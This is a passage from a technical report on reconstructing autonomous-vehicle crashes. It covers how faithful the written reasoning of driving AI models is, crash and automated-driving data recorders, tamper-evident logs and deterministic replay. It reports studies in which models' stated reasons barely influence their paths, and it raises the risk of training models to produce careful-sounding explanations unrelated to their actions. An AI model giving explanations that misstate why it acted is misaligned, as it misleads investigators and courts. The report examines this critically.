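| What information the car was using | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it behaved as it did | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do if something changed | 0.61 | −0.14 |

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The gains in surprising clips are moderate to large, although the confidence interval for prediction runs from 0.20 to 1.01. In ordinary clips, the display group scored half a standard deviation lower on why the car behaved as it did. No difference in ordinary clips was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the study was too small to rule out that concept displays confuse people in routine traffic.

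A human was driving in all of the Las Vegas clips while CW-Net ran in the background. For the surprising clips, the team picked moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour. The concept values therefore didn't cause the movements participants had to explain. The study is good evidence that people can learn from such a display, but it doesn't test whether the display correctly explains a real decision.

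### From highlighted images to written reasons

Earlier researchers tried to show which parts of the image led to a network's decision. Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from camera images using an attention mechanism, which gives some image regions more weight than others. Their system highlighted regions that might have influenced the steering, then identified those that did. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) added written explanations, such as "The car is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane", and aligned them with the driving network's attention.

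A highlighted region shows which part of the image influenced the network's output, but not how the network interpreted it. A pedestrian can be highlighted even if the network treated her as a lamp post. A written explanation can be more specific, but if a separate module writes it, it may not give the network's reason, even when the module looks at the same part of the image.

The driving models of 2025 and 2026 are usually vision-language-action models, in which one system takes in camera images, writes some reasoning and then outputs a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which the company has demonstrated on a real vehicle, is a prominent example. Models in this family write a single sentence about what the car should do and why, such as nudging left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side. The model can then use that sentence to compute the path, but it can also use the images,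 the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction, so the sentence could have little effect on the path.

### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

The basic test of faithfulness is to change or remove the stated reason and see whether the action changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models. They let each model write its reasoning and produce a path, then replaced the reasoning with an edited version and computed the path again with everything else unchanged. Some edits deleted the text, and others reversed the stated decision, for example by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right.

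Even a harmless change of wording can shift the path a little. For each scene, Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused:

effect of an edit = (distance between the edited and original paths) − (distance between the paraphrased and original paths)

Distance here is the average gap between corresponding points on two paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. These are some of the results, in metres:

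| Model and test set | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

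The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its content did. Replacing ORION's written decision with its opposite had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in the text's meaning, but its largest response was only 19% of its response to blanked cameras.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. That seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but slightly too strong for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, and the rewritten decision moved the end of that model's path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is a lot within a traffic lane. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also found that text influenced Alpamayo-1.5. On simulated empty roads, inserting text about braking slowed the car substantially (*d* around −1.0), and inserting text about accelerating sped it up (*d* = 0.60).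 Reinserting the model's own text had no detectable effect, so the insertion itself didn't cause these changes.

The effects were three to five times weaker in the older Alpamayo-R1. The two versions that Manalu and colleagues tested share an architecture, but Alpamayo-1.5 had additional training by reinforcement learning. How a company trains a model may therefore determine how much its written reasons count as evidence, and investigators shouldn't assume that a result for one version holds for the next.

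An earlier paper, *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025), addressed the question by comparing differently trained models. Models trained without written reasoning planned almost as well as those trained with it, but models trained without information about the car's own motion and navigation planned much worse. This suggests that the reasoning was largely a by-product. The result is weaker evidence about any particular model, however, because the paper did not test how one model responds to different reasons.

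### Removing the object and checking the manoeuvre

A written reason also includes a claim about the scene. To test such claims, Manalu and colleagues took an object that a model had cited, erased it from every relevant camera frame with image-editing software, and ran the model again. They did this for 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present.

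The path did not always change with the explanation. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason to nudge right. With the edited images, it wrote that the car should nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Still, the test suggests to investigators that an explanation may be fair evidence of what the network detected but poor evidence of why it acted. Explanations can also be wrong about what is in the scene. In *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck on one route in all four trials.

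A simpler check is whether the car went in the direction given in the text. When AutoVLA's reasoning called for going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one test set and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

For these figures, Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right can count as a move to the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths also ended about 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many were full turns and so easier to match.

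AutoVLA's text matched the direction of its path about nine times in ten, but changing the content of the text had little effect on the path. The high score therefore doesn't show that its reasoning is faithful. The text and the path could both follow from the same navigation instruction, in which case the text would describe the manoeuvre correctly without having caused it.

Mismatches are common by other measures too. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared the steering and acceleration described in models' reasoning with those in their paths. Alpamayo 2 planned better than any other model in the comparison, but its reasoning and path agreed fully in only 14% of scenarios, compared with 30–39% for general-purpose models with no driving-specific training. A company therefore can't use a good driving record to prove that its model's explanations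 are reliable.

It is also unclear how well these models can identify causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in each scene by their role. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a waiting pedestrian may become relevant by stepping out, and a parked car may not matter. The benchmark tested 13 models on these roles and on what would happen if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better weren't reliably better at predicting how the car's path should change. That result compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that a particular explanation was unfaithful. But a model that mistakes an irrelevant object for a cause can write a fluent explanation that doesn't help an investigator.

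### Giving stated facts power over the path

Engineers can avoid some of these doubts by using a visible rule to constrain the path according to the stated facts. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model fill in a fact sheet about each scene, including the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the free distance ahead. A rule-based check then discarded any path from the driving network that contradicted the sheet, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. The system selected the remaining path that the network ranked highest, or kept the network's original choice if no paths remained.

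Every intervention therefore has a recorded reason that caused it, but that reason may be false. The vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real scenes, and it reported the way as clear in a fifth of the real scenes where the car had to stop. Jain and colleagues ask separately whether each fact is right, whether it changed the driving, and whether the change helped. An investigator can ask the same questions, although the first two usually matter more for establishing what happened.

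The benefit to driving remains uncertain. On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score by 2.4 points. It scored 2.0 points higher than a control that altered the path in the same scenes without using the facts, but that difference was within the margin of error. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the gain was 3.6 points and statistically significant, so errors in the fact sheet were probably part of the problem. The check also provides explanations only for its own interventions, so if a car crashed on a path that had passed the check, the investigator still wouldn't know why the network chose that path.

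### What a plausible reason can do in a dispute

Suppose a car hits someone at a crosswalk, and its log contains the sentence "Slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk", but that sentence had little influence on the path the network planned. The network may have planned much as it would have for an empty road. A judge reading the log could still reasonably infer that the network had recognised the danger and that something later, such as the brakes, had failed. The judge would then wrongly blame the brakes, and perhaps the company that supplied them, and engineers who relied on that finding would leave the real fault in place.

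The error can also work against the manufacturer. A written explanation that the car is speeding up because the road is clear looks like an admission of carelessness, even if the car was actually braking for a person left out of the explanation. Written reasoning is especially risky because it resembles a driver's testimony. People are used to asking whether a witness is honest or mistaken, but the car's written reasoning may have had no part in its decision.

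Weak coupling also creates a bad incentive, because a developer could train a model to write more careful-sounding reasons without making it drive more carefully. None of these studies shows a company doing so, but a court should ask how the developer tested the explanations before giving them weight. A useful answer would include results from tests like those of Manalu and colleagues, run on the software version that was in the car and for the kind of claim in dispute. Evidence that text affects a model's speed, for instance, does little to show that its stated reason for swerving was the real one.

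### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

Engineers can defend an imperfect explanation by arguing that it still helps people predict what the car will do. The parked-vehicle case supports them, because the concept values led the driver to predict correctly when the car would move again, even though they played no part in the planner's decision.

This defence applies to a safety driver deciding when to take over and an engineer deciding what to test next, because both can check the explanation against what the car does and drop it if it fails. It also applies to an investigator who treats the explanation as a lead, as the team did when it removed the cone. It doesn't apply to a finding about what caused a particular crash, because an indicator that is right on most drives may be wrong on the one in dispute, and the crash itself can't be repeated to check.

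The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports, citing the project's web page, that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them. An investigator can study the same percentages for as long as necessary, if the car saved them.

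## What the vehicle records

An investigator can study concept values, rejected paths or written reasons only if the car saved them, and most cars save far less. Ordinary crash recorders store how the car moved, and newer ones also store whether a person or the software was driving. Neither kind stores enough to rerun the driving network. Engineers and regulators decide what to record years before a crash, and their decisions determine which questions anyone can answer afterward.

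### A few seconds of motion

The event data recorder (EDR) is usually in the unit that controls the airbags. It continually overwrites a short buffer of readings, and when triggered, it copies the buffer into permanent memory. Under both the US format and UN Regulation No. 160, the main triggers are an airbag firing and a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The saved record shows the car's speed and the use of the accelerator and brake for about five seconds before the trigger, then the change in speed during the impact. The EDR locks the record if an airbag fired; otherwise, a later event can overwrite it.

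An event data recorder (EDR) records how fast the car was going and whether it braked, but not whether a person or a program applied the brakes, or why.

It can also miss collisions with pedestrians. A 2,200 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 39 mph, the impact speed in Tempe, slows by only about 2 km/h, well below the threshold. Regulation No. 160 adds a trigger for pedestrian-protection devices, such as a pop-up bonnet, but a car without such a device may store nothing.

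The UN's vehicle regulators are revising the EDR rules in stages. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks their documents, reports that the working group chose in March 2026 to sample data 10 times a second instead of twice. Regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing crashes, but carmakers objected to the burden. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres between samples at the old rate and 1.5 metres at the new one. Uber's one-second braking delay would have spanned two samples at the old rate, too few to show how it unfolded.

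A five-second record can also be too short to settle a dispute about a handover. In May 2026, Britain's transport department showed the group a sequence of alerts from an NTSB investigation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The car issued a first alert for 5 seconds and a second for 8, then a third telling the driver to put their hands on the wheel. If a car crashed during the third alert, a five-second record ending at the crash would miss the start of the warnings.

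### Who or what was driving

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is meant to settle that kind of dispute. It records event flags, which are short, time-stamped entries, when the automated system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or begins a fallback response such as stopping the car. It also stores time-series data, which are denser readings around a trigger such as a collision and include the car's motion and information from its sensors.

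TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport research company, explains how the flags and the time series are used together. The flags establish the order of events and show whether the automated system was in control. In Great Britain, that can decide whether liability falls on the company legally responsible for the self-driving system or on the person on board. The time series then helps to reconstruct what happened. Severe system failures and unexpected handovers also trigger recording, so the record isn't limited to crashes.

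GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that people could use DSSAD data to settle liability but that this was not the primary goal, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A flag can show clearly that the software was in control, as it would have in the Tempe crash, without showing whether the software drove badly.

Under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, each flag is a small entry that gives the event, its reason where relevant, the date and the time. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version present when the event occurred. A note to the regulation treats 2,500 entries as roughly six months of use. Once the memory is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first.

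The time series takes more space, so its triggers matter more. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for lorries if the recorder has to keep time series for several months. Lorries brake hard fairly often, and each false trigger uses up space. The associations prefer to rely on a detected collision together with an airbag signal or a new independent trigger. They have an interest in cheaper recorders, but the problem is real. However, if a trigger depends on the software detecting a collision and the software fails to detect that the vehicle has hit someone, the recorder may save nothing about the impact.

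### The rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include Japan, China and the United States. The rules are in two texts with closely related content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement that is also open to countries that don't use that system, such as the United States.

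Both regulations require a DSSAD. The forum endorsed guidance on recording in June 2025, in UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The working group then moved that guidance into an annex of each regulation (UNECE, *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*), which made it a condition of approval.

The most important late change specified when a car must record camera images, a field the drafts had left blank. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction dated 16 April 2026, filled in the field with "Mandatory" and an interval from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. UNECE published the same correction for the global regulation. In May, GRVA adopted an amendment that inserted "Mandatory" in the recording annex of the future Regulation No. 185 and removed the brackets marking the paragraph as unsettled. The final June text incorporated GRVA's changes,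 as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) confirms.

Images matter because the rest of the time series largely reflects how the software interpreted the scene. In February 2026, the working group approved definitions of "detected objects" for the DSSAD. A list of detected objects leaves out any pedestrian the perception software missed, but an investigator can spot that pedestrian in images recorded at the same time.

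A seven-second recording would have covered the whole Tempe crash sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact, but it would have missed nearly all of the three minutes in which the operator kept looking down. A recording that short is more useful for examining the software's last decisions than the behavior of the people supervising it.

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies the regulations, sets out some of the access rules. A company may store DSSAD data in the car or elsewhere, but people must be able to retrieve it through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. The public standard lets an investigator read the file without the manufacturer's private software, but it doesn't give the investigator a legal right to the file. Records of when the system switched on and off must also be available on the car's own display, with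 limits on access to the times.

The working group could not agree on fire-resistant storage in February 2026. In November, the Netherlands proposed terms for a successor group that would look into keeping data intact through a fire after a crash. Under the proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the new group would also draft EDR requirements for automated vehicles. The old group had put off those requirements because they overlapped with the DSSAD.

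Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, but it should take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that it would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

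### Europe, China and the United States

Europe has the strictest rules on ordinary crash recorders. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed an EDR. The European Commission's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, amended in 2026, include their own list of events to record. Under Regulation No. 185, manufacturers will be able to get an approval that other countries using the system also recognise.

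China has required EDRs in new passenger cars for several years. Its mandatory national standard for DSSADs, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026, before the UN texts were finished. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's representative at GRVA's January session described a national regulation on automated driving that builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. Two cars with the same software could therefore produce somewhat different records in China and Germany.

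In the United States, federal law doesn't require carmakers to install an event data recorder (EDR), but it prescribes the format of the record if they do. Nearly all new cars have one. In December 2024, the road safety regulator NHTSA decided to lengthen the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raise the sampling rate to 10 samples a second.

No federal rule yet requires a DSSAD, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not change that by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting such a text, but it can give notice that it cannot do so. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on capturing and reporting data, and is taking comments until July 2027.

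American companies can follow voluntary standards instead. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), from the engineering body SAE, sets a common record format and a minimum set of data, because without a human driver the system's data could be the only account of a collision. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* lists 39 data elements covering what the system "saw" and "did". Both are sensible, but a company that ignores them breaks no federal recording rule, so investigators can't count on having this data after a crash.

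### A black box for decisions

EDR and DSSAD rules grew out of crash investigation and vehicle approval, but a related proposal came from the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. They argued in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", which would work like an aircraft's flight recorder but would also store the robot's internal decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. Social robots are robots that work among people, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) includes autonomous vehicles in this category.

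The draft has three types of record:

| Record | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Meta data (one record) | Robot's name, maker, version and serial number; its operator; name and contact details of a responsible person |
| Data data (one record) | Number of stored records; where the next one goes; times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data (many records) | Robot's clock; commanded and actual position of each actuator; sensor readings; camera frames and sound clips; text commands and replies; decision code and reason |

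The recorder writes robot data continuously, without waiting for a trigger. When the memory is full, it overwrites the oldest record. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues admit that this conflicts with their wish for robots to use the log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read its own recorder.

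Storing both each command and its result would help investigators locate a fault in a car. If the log shows a command for full braking but the brakes barely moved, the fault is probably in the brakes. If the command was for gentle braking, investigators would examine the software.

The decision field is the distinctive part and also the weakest. It holds a four-character code and a line of text giving the reason for the decision. A rule-based robot can fill it accurately because the reason is the rule that fired. A driving network has no such rule to record, so a separate module or the network's own text output would have to supply a reason, which might not reflect how the network made the decision. The field is also optional. Only the robot's clock and a checksum are compulsory among the robot-data fields, so a recorder could meet the draft standard while storing almost nothing about decisions.

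### A staged accident in Bristol

The RoboTIPS project, led from Bristol and Oxford, tested such recorders by staging accidents and having people investigate them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these exercises, held in February 2024. The robot was a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things, and its recorder saved 12 values every second.

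Volunteers played the parts. "Paul", wearing the suit, argued with "Mike", his supervisor, and Mike fell and hurt his back. Paul kept working alone against his manager's advice, and a box fell on his face. Paul said the suit had stopped responding, but his manager thought Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the full script. Two other volunteers, who had seen none of it, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

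The investigators needed the log to decide between Paul's account of the second accident and his manager's theory. Every logged value dropped to zero at the moment Paul fell, so they concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, which matched the script. The log could not show that Paul had ignored advice to stop or that nobody was supervising him. The investigators learned those facts from witnesses, and two of their four recommendations concerned how people should work around the suit.

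The scuffle was harder to judge. Mike said Paul had pushed him with the suit's added strength. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which favoured Paul. But a fault that day had stopped the recorder from saving data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators could not tell whether Paul had tried to push Mike, and they reported low confidence.

This was a single one-day exercise with two investigators, and the suit is much simpler than a car. Sampling once a second would also be far too slow for a car, because the whole emergency in Tempe lasted 1.2 seconds. Still, the exercise shows why a log should distinguish a measured zero from a missing value. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of power loss, which is fair because every value dropped together and the wearer reported that his arms froze. A single column of zeros from a car's radar would be much harder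 to interpret.

### What a re-run would need

All these recorders save a description of what happened. To run the driving network again on the same scene, engineers need its actual inputs and the state it was in, which are a different and much larger set of data. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine whether end-to-end systems need separate rules, citing poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after accidents.

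These are the main things a car or its manufacturer would have to keep:

| Item | Why the re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw or losslessly compressed sensor data | Ordinary video compression changes pixel values, and the network may respond to the changes |
| Exact weights and software version | An update can change the decision |
| Calibration of each sensor | The software uses it to convert pixels into positions on the road |
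| Internal memory at the start of the recording | Many networks carry information forward from earlier frames |
| Random seeds | Some systems draw candidate paths at random, and the seed fixes the draw |
| Arrival time of every input | A late frame may miss one planning cycle and enter the next |
| Route instructions, map version and messages from remote staff | These can change the plan even when the images are identical |
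| The original outputs | Without them, nobody can check that the re-run matches the drive |

Even small calibration errors matter. If a camera has turned by half a degree since the factory measured its angle, software using the old value misplaces a pedestrian 50 metres away by about 44 centimetres, which could put her in the lane when she is actually on the kerb.

An accurate replay needs the software's internal memory, which is easy to overlook. If engineers re-ran the Tempe software from two seconds before impact with an empty memory, it would behave as if it had just discarded its tracking history of the woman, whether or not it had done so on the night of the crash. Engineers can save the memory itself or start the recording early enough for the network to rebuild it. The second method works only if the network's memory is short.

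The network's weights are large (2 GB for a billion weights at two bytes each), but the crash recorder doesn't need to store them because every car on the same version has the same ones. The car can save a fingerprint of the weights file while the manufacturer keeps the file itself. This works only if the manufacturer archives every version, along with the code that ran it. Even a complete archive doesn't guarantee that a replay will give identical results, since some processors add numbers in a varying order.

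### How much storage it takes

The obvious objection to saving raw images is their size. For example, a car might have eight cameras, each producing 30 frames a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 12 bits (1.5 bytes) per pixel. Each frame takes 1,920 × 1,080 × 1.5 bytes, or about 3.1 MB, so the eight cameras together produce 240 frames, or about 746 MB, every second.

The table compares this with three options that need less storage. Its figures are based on the assumptions that lossless compression halves the data, that ordinary video uses 5 megabits per second per camera, and that an object list holds 100 objects at 50 bytes each, updated 10 times a second.

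| What the car saves | 14 seconds | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 10.5 GB | 2.7 TB |
| Losslessly compressed images | 5.2 GB | 1.3 TB |
| Ordinary video | 70 MB | 18 GB |
| Object list only | 0.7 MB | 180 MB |

A cheap memory card could hold several serious incidents at ten gigabytes each, but saving every hour of driving is impractical because a drive rated for 600 TB of writing would reach its limit after about 223 hours. A car would therefore hold the last few seconds in working memory and copy them to permanent storage only after a trigger. The copy takes a few seconds, and the crash may cut the power before it finishes, so the recorder needs a small backup power supply.

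For these reasons, some standards use the bottom row. A specification from the ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, keeps data small by storing the outputs of perception in a standard model of the surroundings. That suits its purpose, which includes studying near misses across many vehicles. But engineers can't re-run perception on its own outputs, so although they can test whether the planner reacted properly to the listed objects, they can't find out why an object was missing.

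I/O limits and cost don't justify keeping only ordinary video of serious crashes, though. A rule could require both ordinary video, which lets people see the scene, and a small lossless recording around the same trigger, which would let engineers re-run it.

### What the recordings reveal about people

The EDR protects privacy mainly by omitting data. The text of Regulation No. 160 published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. An EDR file alone therefore doesn't prove which crash it came from, so someone has to document which car it came from and match it to other evidence.

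A DSSAD must record the time because its purpose is to show who was driving at a given moment. Over months, its entries also show when a person used the car, which is the reason for limiting who can see the times on the car's display.

Camera images intrude further on privacy because they show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. The best protection is to record only around triggers, so that the car discards nearly all images within seconds. Blurring faces and number plates is less suitable because it alters the pixels, so a re-run would give the network different input from what it received during the drive. A manufacturer could instead encrypt the original and make a blurred copy for anyone who only needs to view the footage. Cameras inside the car are the most intrusive, but footage of the operator was among the strongest evidence in the Tempe case.

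### Making changes to the log visible

After a crash, the log could seriously harm the company that holds it, so a court will want to know that nobody has edited it.

The draft ethical black box standard protects each record with a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. If a memory fault flips a digit, the checksum no longer matches. But the draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, so a person who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

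A hash chain is harder to defeat. A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256 version. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The recorder calculates the fingerprint *h*ₙ of each new record *r*ₙ together with the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Suppose someone changes record 500 of 1,000 from "braking suppressed" to "braking". Fingerprint 500 changes, and so do all the later ones, because each fingerprint feeds into the next. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of the original last fingerprint can recalculate the chain and see that the result doesn't match the copy.

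Without such a copy, the editor can recalculate the whole chain too. The recorder therefore signs the latest fingerprint at regular intervals with a private key, a secret number that ideally never leaves a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but can't produce one.

A person can still delete the last hundred records and leave a shorter chain that is valid, and a manufacturer that controls the key can still sign a new history. The car can fix both problems by sending each signed fingerprint to an outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer, as it drives. Each transmission takes about a hundred bytes and reveals nothing useful about the journey. A recorder that overwrites old data must also keep a signed fingerprint from the point where the surviving records begin.

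A chain protects records after the recorder has written them, but a component can report falsely in the first place. Man-Ki Yoon and Zhong Shao designed the accountable data logging protocol (ADLP), published in 2019, to address this. When one program in a modular system sends another a message, such as a list of objects, the sender signs it, the receiver returns a signed acknowledgement of what it received, and both log the exchange. If the perception program's log shows that it reported a pedestrian but the planning program's log shows an empty road, the signatures reveal which entry is false. ADLP would be particularly useful where different companies supply the two programs. It offers little protection if the programs collude, or if one company wrote both and holds both signing keys.

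None of these methods ensures that a record is accurate. If a dirty camera produces a blank image, the recorder will sign the blank image. These methods also can't reveal data that the car never wrote because no trigger occurred, a sensor failed, or an engineer decided years earlier not to save it. Regular entries help a little, because a gap becomes visible if the recorder must write a numbered entry every tenth of a second even when nothing happens. But numbering can't expose the absence of a type of data that the recorder was never set to save. In the Bristol exercise, the log would have passed a hash-chain check even though the muscle readings were missing.

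## Running the recorded software again

The best way to test whether a log is complete is to run the same software on it again. If the software reproduces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs, the log almost certainly contains everything that affected the decision. In open-loop replay, the recorded inputs stay the same whatever the software decides.

### From the log back to the decision

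Engineers start by restoring the exact software version that drove the car, with its weights, settings and sensor calibration, on the same model of computer. To find that version, they need a record of which software ran on each drive. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes tests of Baidu's Apollo on a Hongqi electric car, in which the researchers kept an index linking each drive to its recording and software state.

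The engineers then restore the network's internal memory and set the software's clock to the time of the drive. A replay program sends in each recorded message, such as a camera frame or a speed reading, at its recorded time. Another program compares every output with the log entry for the same moment.

The clock is an input that is easy to forget. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared language models on different graphics processors and found that one model's template inserted the current date into every prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different answers for that reason alone, and the differences looked just like a hardware effect.

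Developers already use replay for routine testing. Openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Its *Process replay* test feeds a recorded segment of driving through one program at a time and compares the output with a replay known to be good. *Testing with Replay* describes a similar tool for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. The tool writes the recomputed estimates into the log beside the originals so that an engineer can plot both.

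Testing one program at a time makes faults easier to locate. The planner receives the recorded list of objects, even if the replayed perception software produced a different one, so a mismatch between the planner's new output and the recorded output points to the planner. An end-to-end network has fewer intermediate outputs to compare in this way.

Engineers can replay a program exactly only if the car saved the program's original inputs. According to *Logging*, openpilot keeps all the messages that its programs exchange, but stores the camera streams as ordinary compressed video. Engineers can therefore rerun the planner on the same inputs it received in the car, but they cannot do this for the network that reads the images.

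Replay is also limited in what it can show about different software, because the recorded world is fixed. If a newer version brakes earlier, the recorded images still show the car approaching at its original speed. Open-loop replay can support Uber's claim, reported by Fortune (2019), that its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the Tempe impact. Working out whether the car would then have stopped requires a separate calculation, or a simulator in which the scene reacts. At that point the car had nearly 80 metres left, and it needed less than 30 to stop at Uber's braking limit.

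### What a match or a mismatch means

If the replayed output matches the recorded output bit for bit, this shows that the archived software, weights, memory and inputs are enough to reproduce the recorded decision. Engineers can then pause the replay at any frame and read values that the car never saved.

A match between the rerun and the log doesn't show that the decision was reasonable or that the camera showed the road accurately. It also doesn't rule out forgery, since someone with the software could invent the inputs, run the program and save the results as a consistent log. Signatures made during the drive protect against that.

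A mismatch is harder to interpret, but its pattern gives some clues:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny differences from the first frame | Different processor or maths library | Use the same model of computer as in the car |
| Large differences from the first frame | Wrong version, weights or calibration | Check the files' fingerprints |
| Large differences that fade | Missing internal memory | Start the replay earlier |
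| Exact match, then a sudden break | Lost or reordered message, or an edited log | Check arrival times and signatures |
| A different result in every re-run | Random draws or changing order of execution | Fix the seed and the order |

The last row describes a failure of determinism, the property that the same inputs and starting state always give the same outputs. Most driving software isn't deterministic unless engineers have worked to make it so.

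### Messages in a different order

Many robots and research cars use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), middleware that carries messages between programs. Each program, or node, contains callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer fires. ROS 2 starts callbacks according to real time, so their order depends on how the operating system schedules the work and how long each message takes to arrive.

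*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how timing can change a command. A detector processes camera images, and every 20 milliseconds a planner computes a command from the latest detections. In one run, the planner's command at 40 milliseconds uses image 3, but in another the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses image 2. If the older image leads to a dangerous command, the fault may not recur when engineers repeat the test.

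Processing messages in an order the developers never intended can itself be dangerous. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of Autoware, an open-source driving system. If the software sent a stop command and then a reverse command, the receiving component could process the reverse command first and try to reverse at high speed.

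Slow processing can make the software skip frames. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) examined how much the running time of driving networks varies even when the input stays the same. A camera producing 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. If a network occasionally needs 50 milliseconds and its queue holds only one frame, a new frame can replace one that the network has not yet read. A replay on a faster computer would give the network the frame it skipped on the road.

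Random draws can also differ between runs even when engineers reuse the saved seed. If two threads take numbers from the same sequence, their timing determines which thread gets which number. On a graphics processor, the output may differ even with a fixed seed and a fixed order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that the output of image generators can depend on how many images the processor handles together.

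### Why the same sum can have two answers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has room for about seven. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

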